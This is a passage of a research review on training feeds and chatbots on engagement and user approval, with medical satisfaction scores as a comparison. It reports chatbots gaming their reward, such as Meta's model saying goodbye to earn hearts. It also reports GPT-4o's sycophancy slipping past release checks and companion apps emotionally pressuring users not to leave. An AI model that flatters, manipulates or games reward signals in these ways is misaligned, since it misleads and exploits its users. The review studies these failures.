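Some of the disagreement comes from when researchers asked their questions. In the Twitter experiment, they asked how people felt immediately after each tweet, while in the Facebook and Instagram studies they asked about general attitudes, weeks or months into the experiment. Piccardi and colleagues measured emotions both ways. Participants who saw fewer hostile posts reported about 5 points less anger, on a scale from 0 to 100, when asked in the feed, but the survey at the end showed no significant difference. According to Cunningham and colleagues, staff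 at other platforms have similarly found that changes to ranking can affect how often people report problems such as harassment, but seldom affect well-being or polarisation enough for a typical experiment to detect.

The results also depend on the comparison feed. Switching to a chronological feed removes engagement ranking, but it also stops the platform's algorithms from demoting low-quality posts. Cunningham and colleagues report that Facebook's chronological feed raised the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by 70%. The harm from these posts might have cancelled out any benefit from removing engagement ranking. By contrast, Piccardi and colleagues cut one harmful type of post by 91% and left the rest of the feed nearly unchanged.

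Longer experiments don't necessarily show larger effects. Six months of new rankings produced a smaller shift than seven days without hostile posts, although the six-month experiment measured the gap between the parties and the seven-day one measured only warmth towards the other party. Stray and colleagues could change feeds only in desktop browsers, and people do most of their scrolling on phones, so participants still saw the old ranking for much of the six months.

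The largest uncertainty is what would happen if a platform changed the feed for everyone. When researchers change the feeds of a few thousand people on a network of hundreds of millions, creators have no reason to write differently and friends go on sharing the same things. The experiments therefore don't capture the process that Immorlica and colleagues describe. Some evidence suggests that this omission matters. When Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues hid toxic posts from people's feeds, those people's own posts became less toxic, which would have improved other people's feeds if the change had applied to everyone.

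Stray and colleagues therefore expect a platform-wide change to have larger benefits, because politicians and journalists would gain from being constructive. They may be right, but creators could also learn to write posts that only sound constructive to a classifier. Changing the feeds of a whole city or country would be a better test, but usually only the platform could run it.

### What platforms learned from their own tests

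Companies have run such tests for much longer than academics have. Cunningham (2023), in *Ranking by Engagement*, explains that companies rank by engagement because people with engagement-ranked feeds spend more time on the platform and are consistently more likely to keep using it in the long run than people with chronological feeds. Practitioners writing in Lawfare object that platforms also use many other signals and have to consider the long-term health of their products. The internal tests that Cunningham and colleagues collected support both points.

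Facebook removed several quality signals from the feeds of a random group of users, including those that demoted clickbait and sites full of advertising. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active than everyone else. YouTube saw the reverse pattern when it demoted videos that it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but was higher than the comparison group's after three months.

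Companies typically decide whether to launch a change after an experiment of one or two weeks. On that schedule, Facebook would have dropped its quality signals and YouTube would have kept its trashy videos. Like Bing's faulty search results, these changes had opposite effects on use in the short and long run, but Facebook and YouTube waited long enough to measure the reversal. The tests show that better content can be good for business, but they do not show that users' welfare improved.

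Facebook asked users whether posts were good or bad for the world. Users answered "bad" more often than average, and "good" less often, about the posts with the widest reach, especially the top 1% or 2%. So the gap between engagement and people's own judgement was worst among the posts that the most people saw, a pattern that also appears in mathematical models of Goodhart's law.

Companies have tried several ways to correct for this. Facebook found in 2020 that comments that appealed to people of different political views tended to be of higher quality than those popular with only one side. In 2021, it stopped using the likelihood that people would comment on or share a political post as a reason to promote it, partly reversing the scoring it had introduced in 2018.

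Surveys about individual posts are a more direct correction, and five of the seven platforms at the workshop used them. Several platforms, including YouTube, use a model to predict the missing answers. One company reported that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with real answers, so they accounted for only about 4% of the variation. Such a weak signal can still improve a ranking if it contains information that clicks don't, but optimising it hard would be risky.

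In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues describe a Meta survey that asked users of a video feed how likely they were to come back for more posts like the one they had just seen. They trained a model to predict the answers and used it to raise or lower videos in the ranking. In a 14-day A/B test, visits per user rose by about 0.03%, and users reported less content and marked fewer videos as uninteresting. Bakhshi and colleagues say the test was too short to establish any long-term value to users.

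A second survey question asked people whether a video had been worth their time. Answers to the first question, about returning, raised the accuracy of predictions of who would be back the next day from 78% to 83%, but answers to the second made no difference. A company that chooses survey questions by how well they predict return visits would keep the first and drop the second, although the second comes closer to asking whether the product did people any good.

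## Live tests and incident reports from chatbots tuned to users' reactions

Meta also used return visits to choose a training signal for its chatbot, Meta AI. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained versions of the chatbot to earn the heart reactions that users can leave on a reply, and then tested them on the public. In this study, unlike the experiments with simulated users, real people both supplied the ratings and talked to the trained chatbots.

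### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

To leave a heart, a user holds a finger on a reply and picks the symbol. Only about 0.1% of replies get one. Han and colleagues chose hearts anyway because Meta still collects plenty of them, their meaning is clearly positive, and people who leave them tend to come back. New users whose share of hearts on the first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. For a thumbs-up, the figure was 5%.

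This is weak evidence that hearts measure satisfaction. Enthusiastic people may leave more hearts and also stay longer, whatever the chatbot does. Ten percentage points is also a very large difference, 100 times the average of 0.1%.

The researchers trained a reward model on a million replies to predict which ones would get a heart. They then trained three versions of the chatbot, with weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 on hearts. All three also had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, each judged by a separate reward model. In a live test with randomly assigned users, each version answered at least a million prompts.

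| Weight on hearts | Hearts per million replies | Helpfulness score | Unsafe answers in safety tests | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 1,097 | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 1,280 | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose by 9.7% with the smaller weight and by 28% with the larger one. The smaller rise is uncertain, since its 95% confidence interval runs from 7 to 187 extra hearts per million. That interval is probably too narrow, because one person may send many prompts. The 28% rise is much too large to plausibly be due to chance.

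Han and colleagues report no change in return visits from the live test. If the link between hearts and retention were causal, 280 extra hearts per million replies would raise the odds of a user staying by only about 0.02%. The company may therefore have gained very little retention, which was what made hearts attractive.

Helpfulness scores fell by 4% and 16%. These scores are a reward model's predictions on a fixed set of prompts, so they don't show that users found the chatbot less helpful. The percentages are also hard to interpret because this kind of score has no natural zero. The difference between two scores means more. Under the formula that Meta used to train the helpfulness model, a gap of 0.25 implies

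chance that annotators prefer the original chatbot's answer = 1 / (1 + e^−0.25) ≈ 56%

With no difference in quality the chance would be 50%, so the loss is real but moderate.

Safety also got slightly worse. Users seldom give a heart to a chatbot that refuses a request, so the reward model sometimes gave lower scores to justified refusals. The researchers tried to filter such examples out of its training data, but this had little effect.

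### Why the chatbot learned to say goodbye

People often end a conversation they enjoyed by leaving a heart. In the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to have a heart. The reward model learned this association, so the chatbot could raise its score by saying goodbye more often, even though this doesn't make anyone more satisfied.

The version with the largest weight on hearts repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. In another example, a user returned to a conversation with a greeting, and the chatbot replied that it had been nice chatting. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. Meta had picked hearts partly because they predict that people will return, but the chatbot learned from them to end conversations early.

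The goodbyes explain only a small part of the rise in hearts. If a reply with "bye" is twice as likely to get a heart, raising the share of such replies from 0.72% to 2.8% should increase hearts by about 2%, but they rose by 28%. Most of the increase probably came from a change of tone, as the chatbot became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

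The cheerful tone is harder to judge than the goodbyes, because some people may prefer a warmer chatbot. But the reward model was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, so a chatbot could earn more hearts without becoming more accurate. An engineer who searched the replies for "bye" would find the most obvious fault but could easily miss a subtler one in the remaining 26 percentage points.

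Han and colleagues limited the problem by trying several weights, and they consider 0.1 a reasonable balance. They also suggest replacing the weighted mixture with a constraint, so that the chatbot would be rewarded for hearts only if the reply also had a high helpfulness score. A goodbye could then earn that reward when the person is leaving, but not when they have just said hello.

In the actual training, each score had its own set of practice prompts, so an unhelpful goodbye wasn't penalised for being unhelpful on the prompts meant for hearts. The constraint would fix this, but Han and colleagues haven't tested it, and it would work only as well as the helpfulness model does. When Williams and colleagues filtered out harmful conversations in their simulation, their chatbot learned behaviour that the filter missed.

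### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran into a related problem on a much larger scale when it added thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to GPT-4o's training. OpenAI writes that, as well as flattering people, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

Besides using the clicks, the update changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and gave it more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but the company believes that together they weakened the main training signal, which had limited sycophancy.

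Meta's weights show how this can happen. Adding 0.3 for hearts to weights that previously summed to 1 cuts helpfulness's share of the total from 70% to 54%, even though its weight stays at 0.7. OpenAI hasn't published its weights, and it calls its explanation an early assessment. It doesn't report retraining the model without the clicks, which would be the most direct way to find out how much they contributed.

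Several checks failed to stop the release:

- OpenAI's standard tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, but none of the tests it required before a release measured sycophancy.
- The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned users with bad intentions, whereas a sycophantic model can harm a user who has none.
- Nobody had explicitly asked the expert testers, some of whom were uneasy about the model, to look for sycophancy.
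- The A/B test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between answers and patterns of use.

The A/B test was a poor safeguard because it relied partly on the same kind of click that OpenAI had just added to the training, and a model trained to earn users' approval will tend to do well on a test that measures approval.

OpenAI gave the good figures more weight than the testers' unease and finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

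OpenAI then said that problems with honesty, reliability or personality could now block a release, even if the only evidence was a tester's judgement and the A/B test looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. The first change matters most, because good figures could previously outweigh a tester's concerns. Outsiders can't easily tell how often OpenAI has blocked a release on these grounds.

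### Allegations of harm, and evidence from real conversations

OpenAI's account describes the model's behavior but not what happened to its users. The most serious claims about harm concern companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends or romantic partners. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) cites press reports about a man who ended his life after a chatbot on the app Chai had allegedly encouraged him, and about a mother who holds a Character.ai chatbot responsible for her son's suicide. Both cases led to disputes with the companies.

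These are allegations, and a court would have to consider what the chatbot wrote, what else was happening in the person's life and what the company could have foreseen. As with the Los Angeles verdict, a ruling against a company wouldn't show how common such harm is. It also wouldn't necessarily show that training on users' reactions caused the harm, because a chatbot can respond badly to someone in crisis for many other reasons.

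Records of ordinary conversations are better evidence of how often things go wrong. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, language models read and rated the conversations and summarised them in groups. The researchers, two of whom worked at Anthropic, looked for three ways in which a conversation could weaken a user's judgement: confirming false beliefs, making moral judgements on the user's behalf, and taking over personal decisions or writing personal messages.

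Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorting someone's beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate and severe cases made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Usually the user proposed the false belief, Claude agreed emphatically, and the user built on the answer.

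Most of these ratings describe a risk, because a transcript rarely shows what someone did afterwards. But in 0.048% of conversations the user seemed to have adopted a false belief, and in 0.018% the user had acted against their own values. Some had sent a partner or relative messages that Claude wrote, and regretted it immediately. Others had ended relationships or confronted people because of conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed, and most of them still believed the theories.

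Sharma and colleagues examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three kinds of risk, conversations with a moderate or severe risk got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The pattern was similar across topics, so it doesn't merely reflect more generous ratings for personal conversations.

Ratings were also above average when a user had apparently come to believe something false. They were well below average when the user had acted against their own values or accepted a moral judgement that wasn't really theirs, probably because the signs of this often included regret. Users can give a chatbot a low rating for harm they have noticed, but someone who now believes in a conspiracy has no reason to, much like Bob in Carroll and colleagues' example.

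The study can't show that weakening people's judgement caused the higher ratings. Each thumbs-up or thumbs-down applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful answer. People who ask for a ready-made message and get one may be pleased because Claude did as they asked. Users who leave ratings are a small and unusual group, and the language models that judged the conversations sometimes made mistakes.

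Sharma and colleagues also tested whether Anthropic's training would reward such answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite them, had Claude produce 32 answers to each, and used one of the company's reward models to pick the best from larger and larger groups. The reward model had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. As the groups grew, the share of harmful answers among those picked changed little. Anthropic's reward model is therefore safer than raw thumbs-up clicks might have been, but it didn't correct the problem.

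### Chatbots built to keep people talking

Some makers of companion apps have trained chatbots directly on engagement, rather than on approval as Meta and OpenAI did. The company behind Chai published its method in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023). In it, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues argued that the most important quality of a social chatbot is how engaging and entertaining it is, and that captivated users will keep talking.

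The main reward model learned to predict whether a user would answer a reply. The chatbot drafted several replies to each message and showed the user the one that the reward model scored highest. In live tests against the same chatbot without the reward model, this made conversations up to 70% longer. In groups of at least 10,000 new users, it raised retention over a month by more than 30%. The underlying model had 6 billion parameters, which is tiny by today's standards.

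Irvine and colleagues measured conversation length, return visits, star ratings and how often users asked for a different reply. None of these measures distinguishes users who enjoyed an interactive story from users who felt unable to leave.

At Meta, a friendly goodbye was more likely than average to get a heart, whereas Chai's method counted the last reply before someone left as a failure, however satisfied the person was. One might therefore expect training like Chai's to produce chatbots that resist goodbyes.

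De Freitas and colleagues tested whether companion apps do this. They had GPT-4o play a user who exchanged four messages with a companion and then said goodbye, and repeated this 200 times on each of six popular apps. Two of the researchers then judged whether the app's reply used emotional pressure, for example by suggesting that the user was leaving too soon or that the chatbot would suffer.

| App | Goodbyes met with emotional pressure |
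|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five apps is 37.4%. Flourish, a mental health app that belongs to a public benefit corporation, never used such pressure, so a companion chatbot can operate without it.

The results don't fit a simple explanation based on training for engagement. Chai, the only one of the five companies known to have trained on whether users reply, had the lowest rate, though its system may have changed a lot in the two years between the studies. De Freitas and colleagues don't know whether the behaviour comes from training, developers' instructions or something else. On three of the apps, they talked to randomly chosen popular characters, some of which may be clingy because their creators wanted them to be.

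### What happens when a chatbot resists a goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues next tested whether the pressure works. After 15 minutes with a chatbot, 1,161 participants said goodbye and received one of six replies, five of them modelled on the apps' replies. They could then leave or continue for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people only read such an exchange and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using the app.

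| Reply to the goodbye | Extra time | Extra messages | Intention to quit the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm, in role-play | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Begs the user not to go | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

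All five kinds of pressure kept people chatting longer than a neutral goodbye did. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the hint, and anger explained some of the extra messages after the other replies. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. In a sample of those who wrote back, about three quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, many of them politely.

The hint kept people longest and made them no more likely to say they would quit. It would therefore score better than begging or grabbing in an A/B test that tracked both extra time and cancellations, even if nobody at the company meant to manipulate users.

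The harm in this experiment was small, since the most effective reply took up about 80 seconds of people's time. Participants were paid and new to the chatbot, and their stated intention to quit an imaginary app may differ from what real customers do. A replication found that the hint worked about equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen. Neither experiment can show how such appeals affect someone who hears them every night for a year.

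### Trials that lasted weeks

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial that researchers at MIT and OpenAI ran with 981 people to study longer use. Each participant talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned people to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked.

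The best-known result is that people who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier at the end, saw less of other people and were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot, even after the researchers adjusted for how they were at the start. But participants chose how long to talk, so this result is a correlation even though the trial was randomised. Someone who had a lonely month may have talked more because of it.

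The randomised comparisons gave smaller and more mixed results. People using the expressive voice talked for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for those using text. Among people who talked for the same length of time, those using either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than those using text. Discussing personal topics made people slightly lonelier, but less dependent, than choosing their own topics did. Even these comparisons are not fully random, because the researchers adjusted for how long people talked, which the voice itself affected.

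Average loneliness and time with other people both fell slightly over the four weeks, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain both changes. The trial also provides little evidence about heavy users. Participants received $100, according to the companion report, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), and averaged 5.3 minutes a day, barely above the required minimum. The heaviest user averaged 28 minutes.

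A later analysis of the same trial, *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), found that daily conversations shifted people's preferences for whom to talk to away from humans and towards AI, but only when the conversations were personal.

Shi and colleagues also ran two experiments in which people spent five minutes describing an emotional experience to an AI or another participant. They asked people which partner they preferred, then assigned one at random. Afterwards, 70% of those who had talked to the AI chose an AI for next time, compared with 46% of those who had talked to a person. The shift occurred even among people who had originally wanted a human.

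This preference could raise a chatbot's engagement figures without making anyone worse off. The human alternative was a stranger rather than a friend, and some people may have learned that the AI was more supportive than they had expected. The result is more worrying if people also start choosing the AI for conversations they would otherwise have had with friends or family. The two short experiments didn't measure whether this happens.

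### Warmth that wears off

A British trial came closer to testing what happens when a company makes its chatbot more appealing. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted the internal activity of a Llama model to make it act warmer and more eager for a relationship, or colder and more formal. They assigned each of 2,028 adults one version to talk to every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 had only a single conversation.

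In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 0–100 scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. The warm versions never seemed more helpful. But people who talked to them felt about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and this difference grew over the month. The most appealing versions were only moderately warm, so a company that kept adding warmth would eventually make its chatbot less appealing.

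Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term ratings overestimate how much people will like a relationship-seeking chatbot later. Training on first-week ratings would reward warmth that loses most of its advantage by the fourth week. People grew more attached over four weeks of use, but the study found no discernible benefit to their psychological or social health, though this isn't evidence of harm.

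Other trials have found benefits. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a randomised trial of a well-being app for students, loneliness and the sense of belonging at university both changed slightly in the app's favour. Students used the app about 3.5 days a week, though the researchers required only two, so voluntary use can accompany a modest benefit. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes experiments in which AI companions temporarily relieved loneliness about as well as talking to a human stranger did. In another study, texting an AI companion every day helped less than texting a randomly chosen fellow participant, though the human pairs had briefly met in person.

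The longest of these studies, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), followed people who had already chosen a companion app. It surveyed 1,182 users of Character.ai, then 439 of them again about a year later. People who used the app intensively at the start tended to still do so a year later, and those who were using it intensively at that point reported lower well-being and less time with other people in person. The associations were weak, and intensive use at the start had no direct link to well-being a year later.

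Zhang and colleagues suggest that the chatbots take time away from human company. Their data fit that explanation, but the researchers measured later chatbot use, time with other people and later well-being in the same survey. People whose social lives had shrunk for other reasons might have turned to the app for company. Also, nearly two thirds of the original users never answered the second survey.

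## Studies that compare satisfaction scores with how people fare

Many of the chatbot trials relied on people's own reports of how lonely, sad or satisfied they felt. Those reports could differ from people's welfare even if a company measured them honestly, with no leading questions or deleted complaints. This matters because a company might reasonably train its system to raise them instead of clicks. Much of the evidence on how satisfaction scores relate to welfare comes from American medicine, where insurers have for years paid hospitals and doctors partly according to patients' ratings.

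### What an honest score can miss

People in a good mood may rate everything more highly. A music app that asks listeners how happy they are just after a favourite song will get higher ratings than one that asks on a Monday morning. Jerant, Fiscella and colleagues (2019) found that satisfaction was also linked to mental health, which is more lasting than mood. In their study, *Patient Satisfaction with Clinicians and Short-Term Mortality in a US National Sample*, people who scored 10 points higher on a 100-point mental health scale had roughly 50% higher odds of being in the most satisfied quarter of patients.

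Satisfaction scores also depend on who answers the survey. The response rate to the national survey that Jerant and colleagues used fell from 65.8% to 47.7% between 2000 and 2015. College graduates had 25% lower odds of being highly satisfied than people who had never attended high school, so a clinic in a university town could score worse than one elsewhere with equally good doctors. Jerant and colleagues note that, in most studies of primary care, patients' characteristics explain more of the variation in scores than doctors' characteristics do.

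*Let Us Take It into Our Own Hands* distinguishes patient experience, which is what happened from the patient's point of view, from satisfaction, which probably reflects what the patient expected. Someone who expects to wait four hours may be pleased with two, so a hospital could raise satisfaction by teaching people to expect less.

Patients also can't rate what they don't know. They can tell whether a surgeon was polite, but seldom whether the operation was necessary. When pay depends on the score, staff have a reason to ask for top marks or to give patients whatever they request.

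### Satisfied patients who died sooner

*The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) used the same national survey to study 51,946 adults for two years each. In the first year, people answered four questions about how well their doctors communicated and rated their care overall from 0 to 10. The researchers compared the most satisfied quarter with the least satisfied, adjusting for factors such as age, income, illness and earlier use of care.

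In the second year, care for the most satisfied patients cost 8.8% more, and their odds of a hospital stay were 12% higher. Fenton and colleagues also tracked deaths among 36,428 of the participants for an average of 3.9 years. The most satisfied had a 26% higher risk of dying (95% confidence interval 5% to 53%).

One possible explanation is that doctors please patients by agreeing to unnecessary tests and drugs, some of which do harm. Fenton and colleagues cite evidence that doctors whose pay depends more on satisfaction are more likely to order advanced scans for acute back pain. Another possible explanation is that very sick people may rely more on their doctors and like them more. But when the researchers excluded people in poor health with three or more chronic diseases, the difference in the risk of death grew to 44%.

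Within months, Friedberg, Safran and Schneider (2012) suggested in *Satisfied to Death* that the result might be spurious. Jerant and colleagues, including three of the four original researchers, later repeated the analysis with 92,952 people, 907 of whom died within two years. They found a link between satisfaction and death only when they compared people who reported similar health. In that comparison, the most satisfied quarter had 57% higher odds of dying. The link held for women but not for men, which nobody had predicted.

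Satisfied patients described themselves as healthier than other people but didn't live longer. Either harmful treatment or a cheerful temperament could explain this. If cheerful people rate both their doctors and their own health generously, a cheerful patient who reports "good" health will on average be sicker than a gloomy one who gives the same answer. Adjusting for chronic diseases and use of care didn't weaken the link, which is some evidence against temperament as the explanation.

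Xu, Buta and colleagues (2015), in *Methodological Considerations When Studying the Association between Patient‐Reported Care Experiences and Mortality*, reanalyzed the 2000–2005 data and separated deaths that medical care might have prevented from those it could not. Satisfaction was significantly linked only to deaths that care could not have prevented. This makes poor treatment a less likely explanation for the link, although harm from unnecessary treatment might not appear among the preventable deaths. Of the five survey questions, only the one about whether doctors spent enough time with the patient was significantly linked to death, and doctors may spend more time with people who are dying. More than half of the patients moved to a different quarter of the satisfaction scale within a year, so a single answer is a poor guide to someone's care over several years.

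### Better-rated hospitals with fewer deaths

Comparisons between whole hospitals give the opposite result. Wang (2018), in *Association Between the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Service Hospital Star Rating*, studied 3,076 hospitals when Medicare, the US government's insurance for older people, based its star ratings solely on patients' reports of their experience. Among patients with a heart attack, heart failure or pneumonia, 9.8% died within 30 days at five-star hospitals, compared with 11.2% at one-star hospitals, after adjustment for differences between patients and between hospitals. Readmission rates were also lower, at 18.7% compared with 22.9%. *Association Between Medicare Summary Star Ratings* (2016) also reports fewer complications at better-rated hospitals.

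*Exploring the association between patient satisfaction and hospital quality* (Kang, Liu and colleagues, July 2026) compared patient surveys with the safety grades that Leapfrog, a hospital rating programme, gave to 1,390 hospitals. Here too, patients' overall ratings were higher at hospitals with better grades, averaging 3.34 out of 5 at those with an A and 2.20 at those with a D.

These results and Fenton and colleagues' result can both be true, because a well-run hospital may please more patients and save more lives than other hospitals, even if its satisfied patients are more likely to die than its dissatisfied ones. The figures in this table are invented.

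| Hospital | Satisfied patients | Deaths among them | Dissatisfied patients | Deaths among them | Overall death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well run | 800 | 24 (3%) | 200 | 4 (2%) | 2.8% |
| Badly run | 400 | 20 (5%) | 600 | 24 (4%) | 4.4% |

The hospital with more satisfied patients has the lower death rate, yet within each hospital satisfied patients die more often than other patients. The same is true when the two hospitals are combined (3.7% compared with 3.5%). Kang and colleagues warn that hospital averages can't show whether the individual patients who reported better experiences got safer care. The studies also cover different patients and periods. Wang counted deaths in the month after a serious illness, while Fenton and colleagues followed people for years, whatever care they had received.

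*Towards a Quality Care Climate Perspective* argues that researchers should take the hospital environment into account because good staffing or management could improve both ratings and survival. If this explains the link between the two, a hospital that raised its ratings in some other way, such as by serving better food, might not save any lives.

A hospital could even raise its score by treating fewer kinds of patients. *Comparison of Services Available in 5 Star and Non–5 Star Patient Experience* (2019) reports that 24% of five-star hospitals offered neurology, compared with 70% of the others. For neonatal intensive care, the figures were 2% and 32%. Software designed to maximise the rating might therefore recommend closing the neurology ward, even if every patient answered the survey truthfully.

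### Why Medicare stopped paying for pain scores

Medicare's hospital survey once asked patients how often their pain was well controlled and how often staff did everything they could to help with it, according to the U.S. Pain Foundation. The answers affected hospitals' pay. Doctors' groups and members of Congress feared that this encouraged hospitals to prescribe opioids, and clinicians interviewed for *Clinical perspectives on hospitals’ role in the opioid epidemic* said they felt that pressure.

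CMS (2016), the agency that runs Medicare, stated that there was "no empirical evidence of such an effect" but took the pain questions out of the payment formula to remove any financial pressure clinicians might feel. New questions asked only whether staff had talked to patients about their pain and how to treat it. CMS (2018) dropped those too, starting with patients discharged in October 2019, citing a presidential commission on opioids, a new law and the risk of unintended consequences.

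The evidence suggests that prescribing more opioids after surgery wouldn't have raised the scores. According to NEJM, Lee, Hu and colleagues compared prescriptions with pain scores for 31,481 surgical patients at 47 Michigan hospitals. HealthExec's *Prescribing more opioids won’t affect HCAHPS scores* reports an average score of 69.5 in the lowest-prescribing fifth of hospitals and 69.1 in the highest. *Association of Postoperative Opioid Prescription Size and Patient Satisfaction* (Fry, Howard and colleagues, 2021) found that 83% of patients given the smallest prescription were satisfied, compared with 85% of those given one 30 times larger.

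These studies don't show whether the payments led doctors to prescribe more. A doctor who wrongly believed that opioids raised scores might have prescribed more of them, whereas an AI system trained on the scores could learn that larger prescriptions didn't raise scores. The averages may also hide the cases that doctors worried about most. In earlier research that Jerant and colleagues cite, patients were less satisfied when doctors refused their requests.

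Satisfaction scores may not reflect even what patients feel directly, such as pain. *Impact of opioid-free analgesia on pain severity and patient satisfaction after discharge* followed 4,273 surgical patients in 25 countries. Those with an opioid prescription typically spent 20% of the week after discharge in severe pain, compared with 10% for the others, but median satisfaction with pain treatment was 90 out of 100 in both groups. Doctors tend to prescribe opioids to people they expect to be in more pain, so the opioids didn't necessarily cause the difference in pain.

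### How flattery affects a quarrel

The medical studies are observational, so they can't establish whether what pleases people also harms them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this for chatbots with randomised experiments in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. The 2025 preprint covered two experiments with 1,604 people, and the version published in *Science* in March 2026 added a third, for a total of 2,405.

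The team first tested 11 language models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but on average the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

In two of the experiments, people imagined themselves in such a conflict and read either a reply that approved of their behaviour or one that criticised it. In the other, they discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows how the approving replies changed people's answers compared with the critical ones.

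| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined quarrel, adviser described as a human or an AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Own quarrel, live chat | 800 | +25% | −10% |

People rated the approving replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the live chat, they also trusted the approving chatbot more and were 13% more willing to use it again. When participants wrote letters to the other person in the quarrel, 75% apologised or admitted fault after criticism, compared with 50% after approval.

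Using a neutral tone or telling participants that the adviser was an AI did not significantly reduce the effect on their judgement. Participants often called the approving chatbot "objective" or "fair", although its replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. A company that chose between these chatbots by user ratings would pick the flattering one, much as OpenAI did with its GPT-4o update. Those ratings would leave out the views of the other person in the quarrel, because only users are surveyed.

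Cheng and colleagues compared approving replies with critical ones but had no neutral comparison, so the difference in people's willingness to apologise may have come from the criticism rather than the approval. They had tried neutral replies but found that people often took them as approval. The researchers also measured intentions straight after a single conversation, and all the participants lived in the United States. Some participants in the live chats may have been in the right, in which case an apology wouldn't necessarily have been the better outcome.

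A letter in *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, responds that the findings establish a causal link between how companies align their models and how people behave. This goes further than the experiments, which varied the chatbot's replies but not its training. They therefore can't show that training on ratings produces flattery, though users' ratings of real Claude conversations are consistent with that idea.

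### The case for asking people anyway

Ratings can reveal failures that records of use would miss. At Bing, for example, asking users whether they had found what they wanted would probably have exposed the bad search results. According to a presentation from UCLA, patients are the "best or only source" of information about some parts of their care, such as whether anyone explained a new medicine in words they understood, and improving their experience doesn't lead to worse or wasteful treatment. The hospital comparisons support this second claim better than the studies of individuals do.

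Ignoring ratings also means that someone else must decide what is good for people. Cheng and colleagues relied on the votes of Reddit users for the imagined quarrels, and other people may not share those users' norms. Dropping the pain questions also had a drawback, because a hospital that leaves patients in pain no longer loses money for it under that part of the formula.

Companies may therefore do better to change how they ask users about satisfaction. Waiting to ask can help when people come to notice a problem, as in the British trial where warm chatbots lost most of their advantage over four weeks, but it won't help when people still believe what a flattering chatbot told them.

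OpenAI's test of the GPT-4o update included asking people to compare two answers, and the results still favoured the update, so such comparisons are not enough by themselves. Cheng and colleagues showed each participant only one kind of reply, so their experiments do not show whether people would still prefer flattery if they also read a critical answer.

The re-examination of Wen and colleagues' study offers some support for giving raters more information. Restoring the full stories helped, but the re-examination used no human raters. Giving real users the missing information can be expensive or impossible. Someone asking about a quarrel, for example, would need to hear the other person's side.

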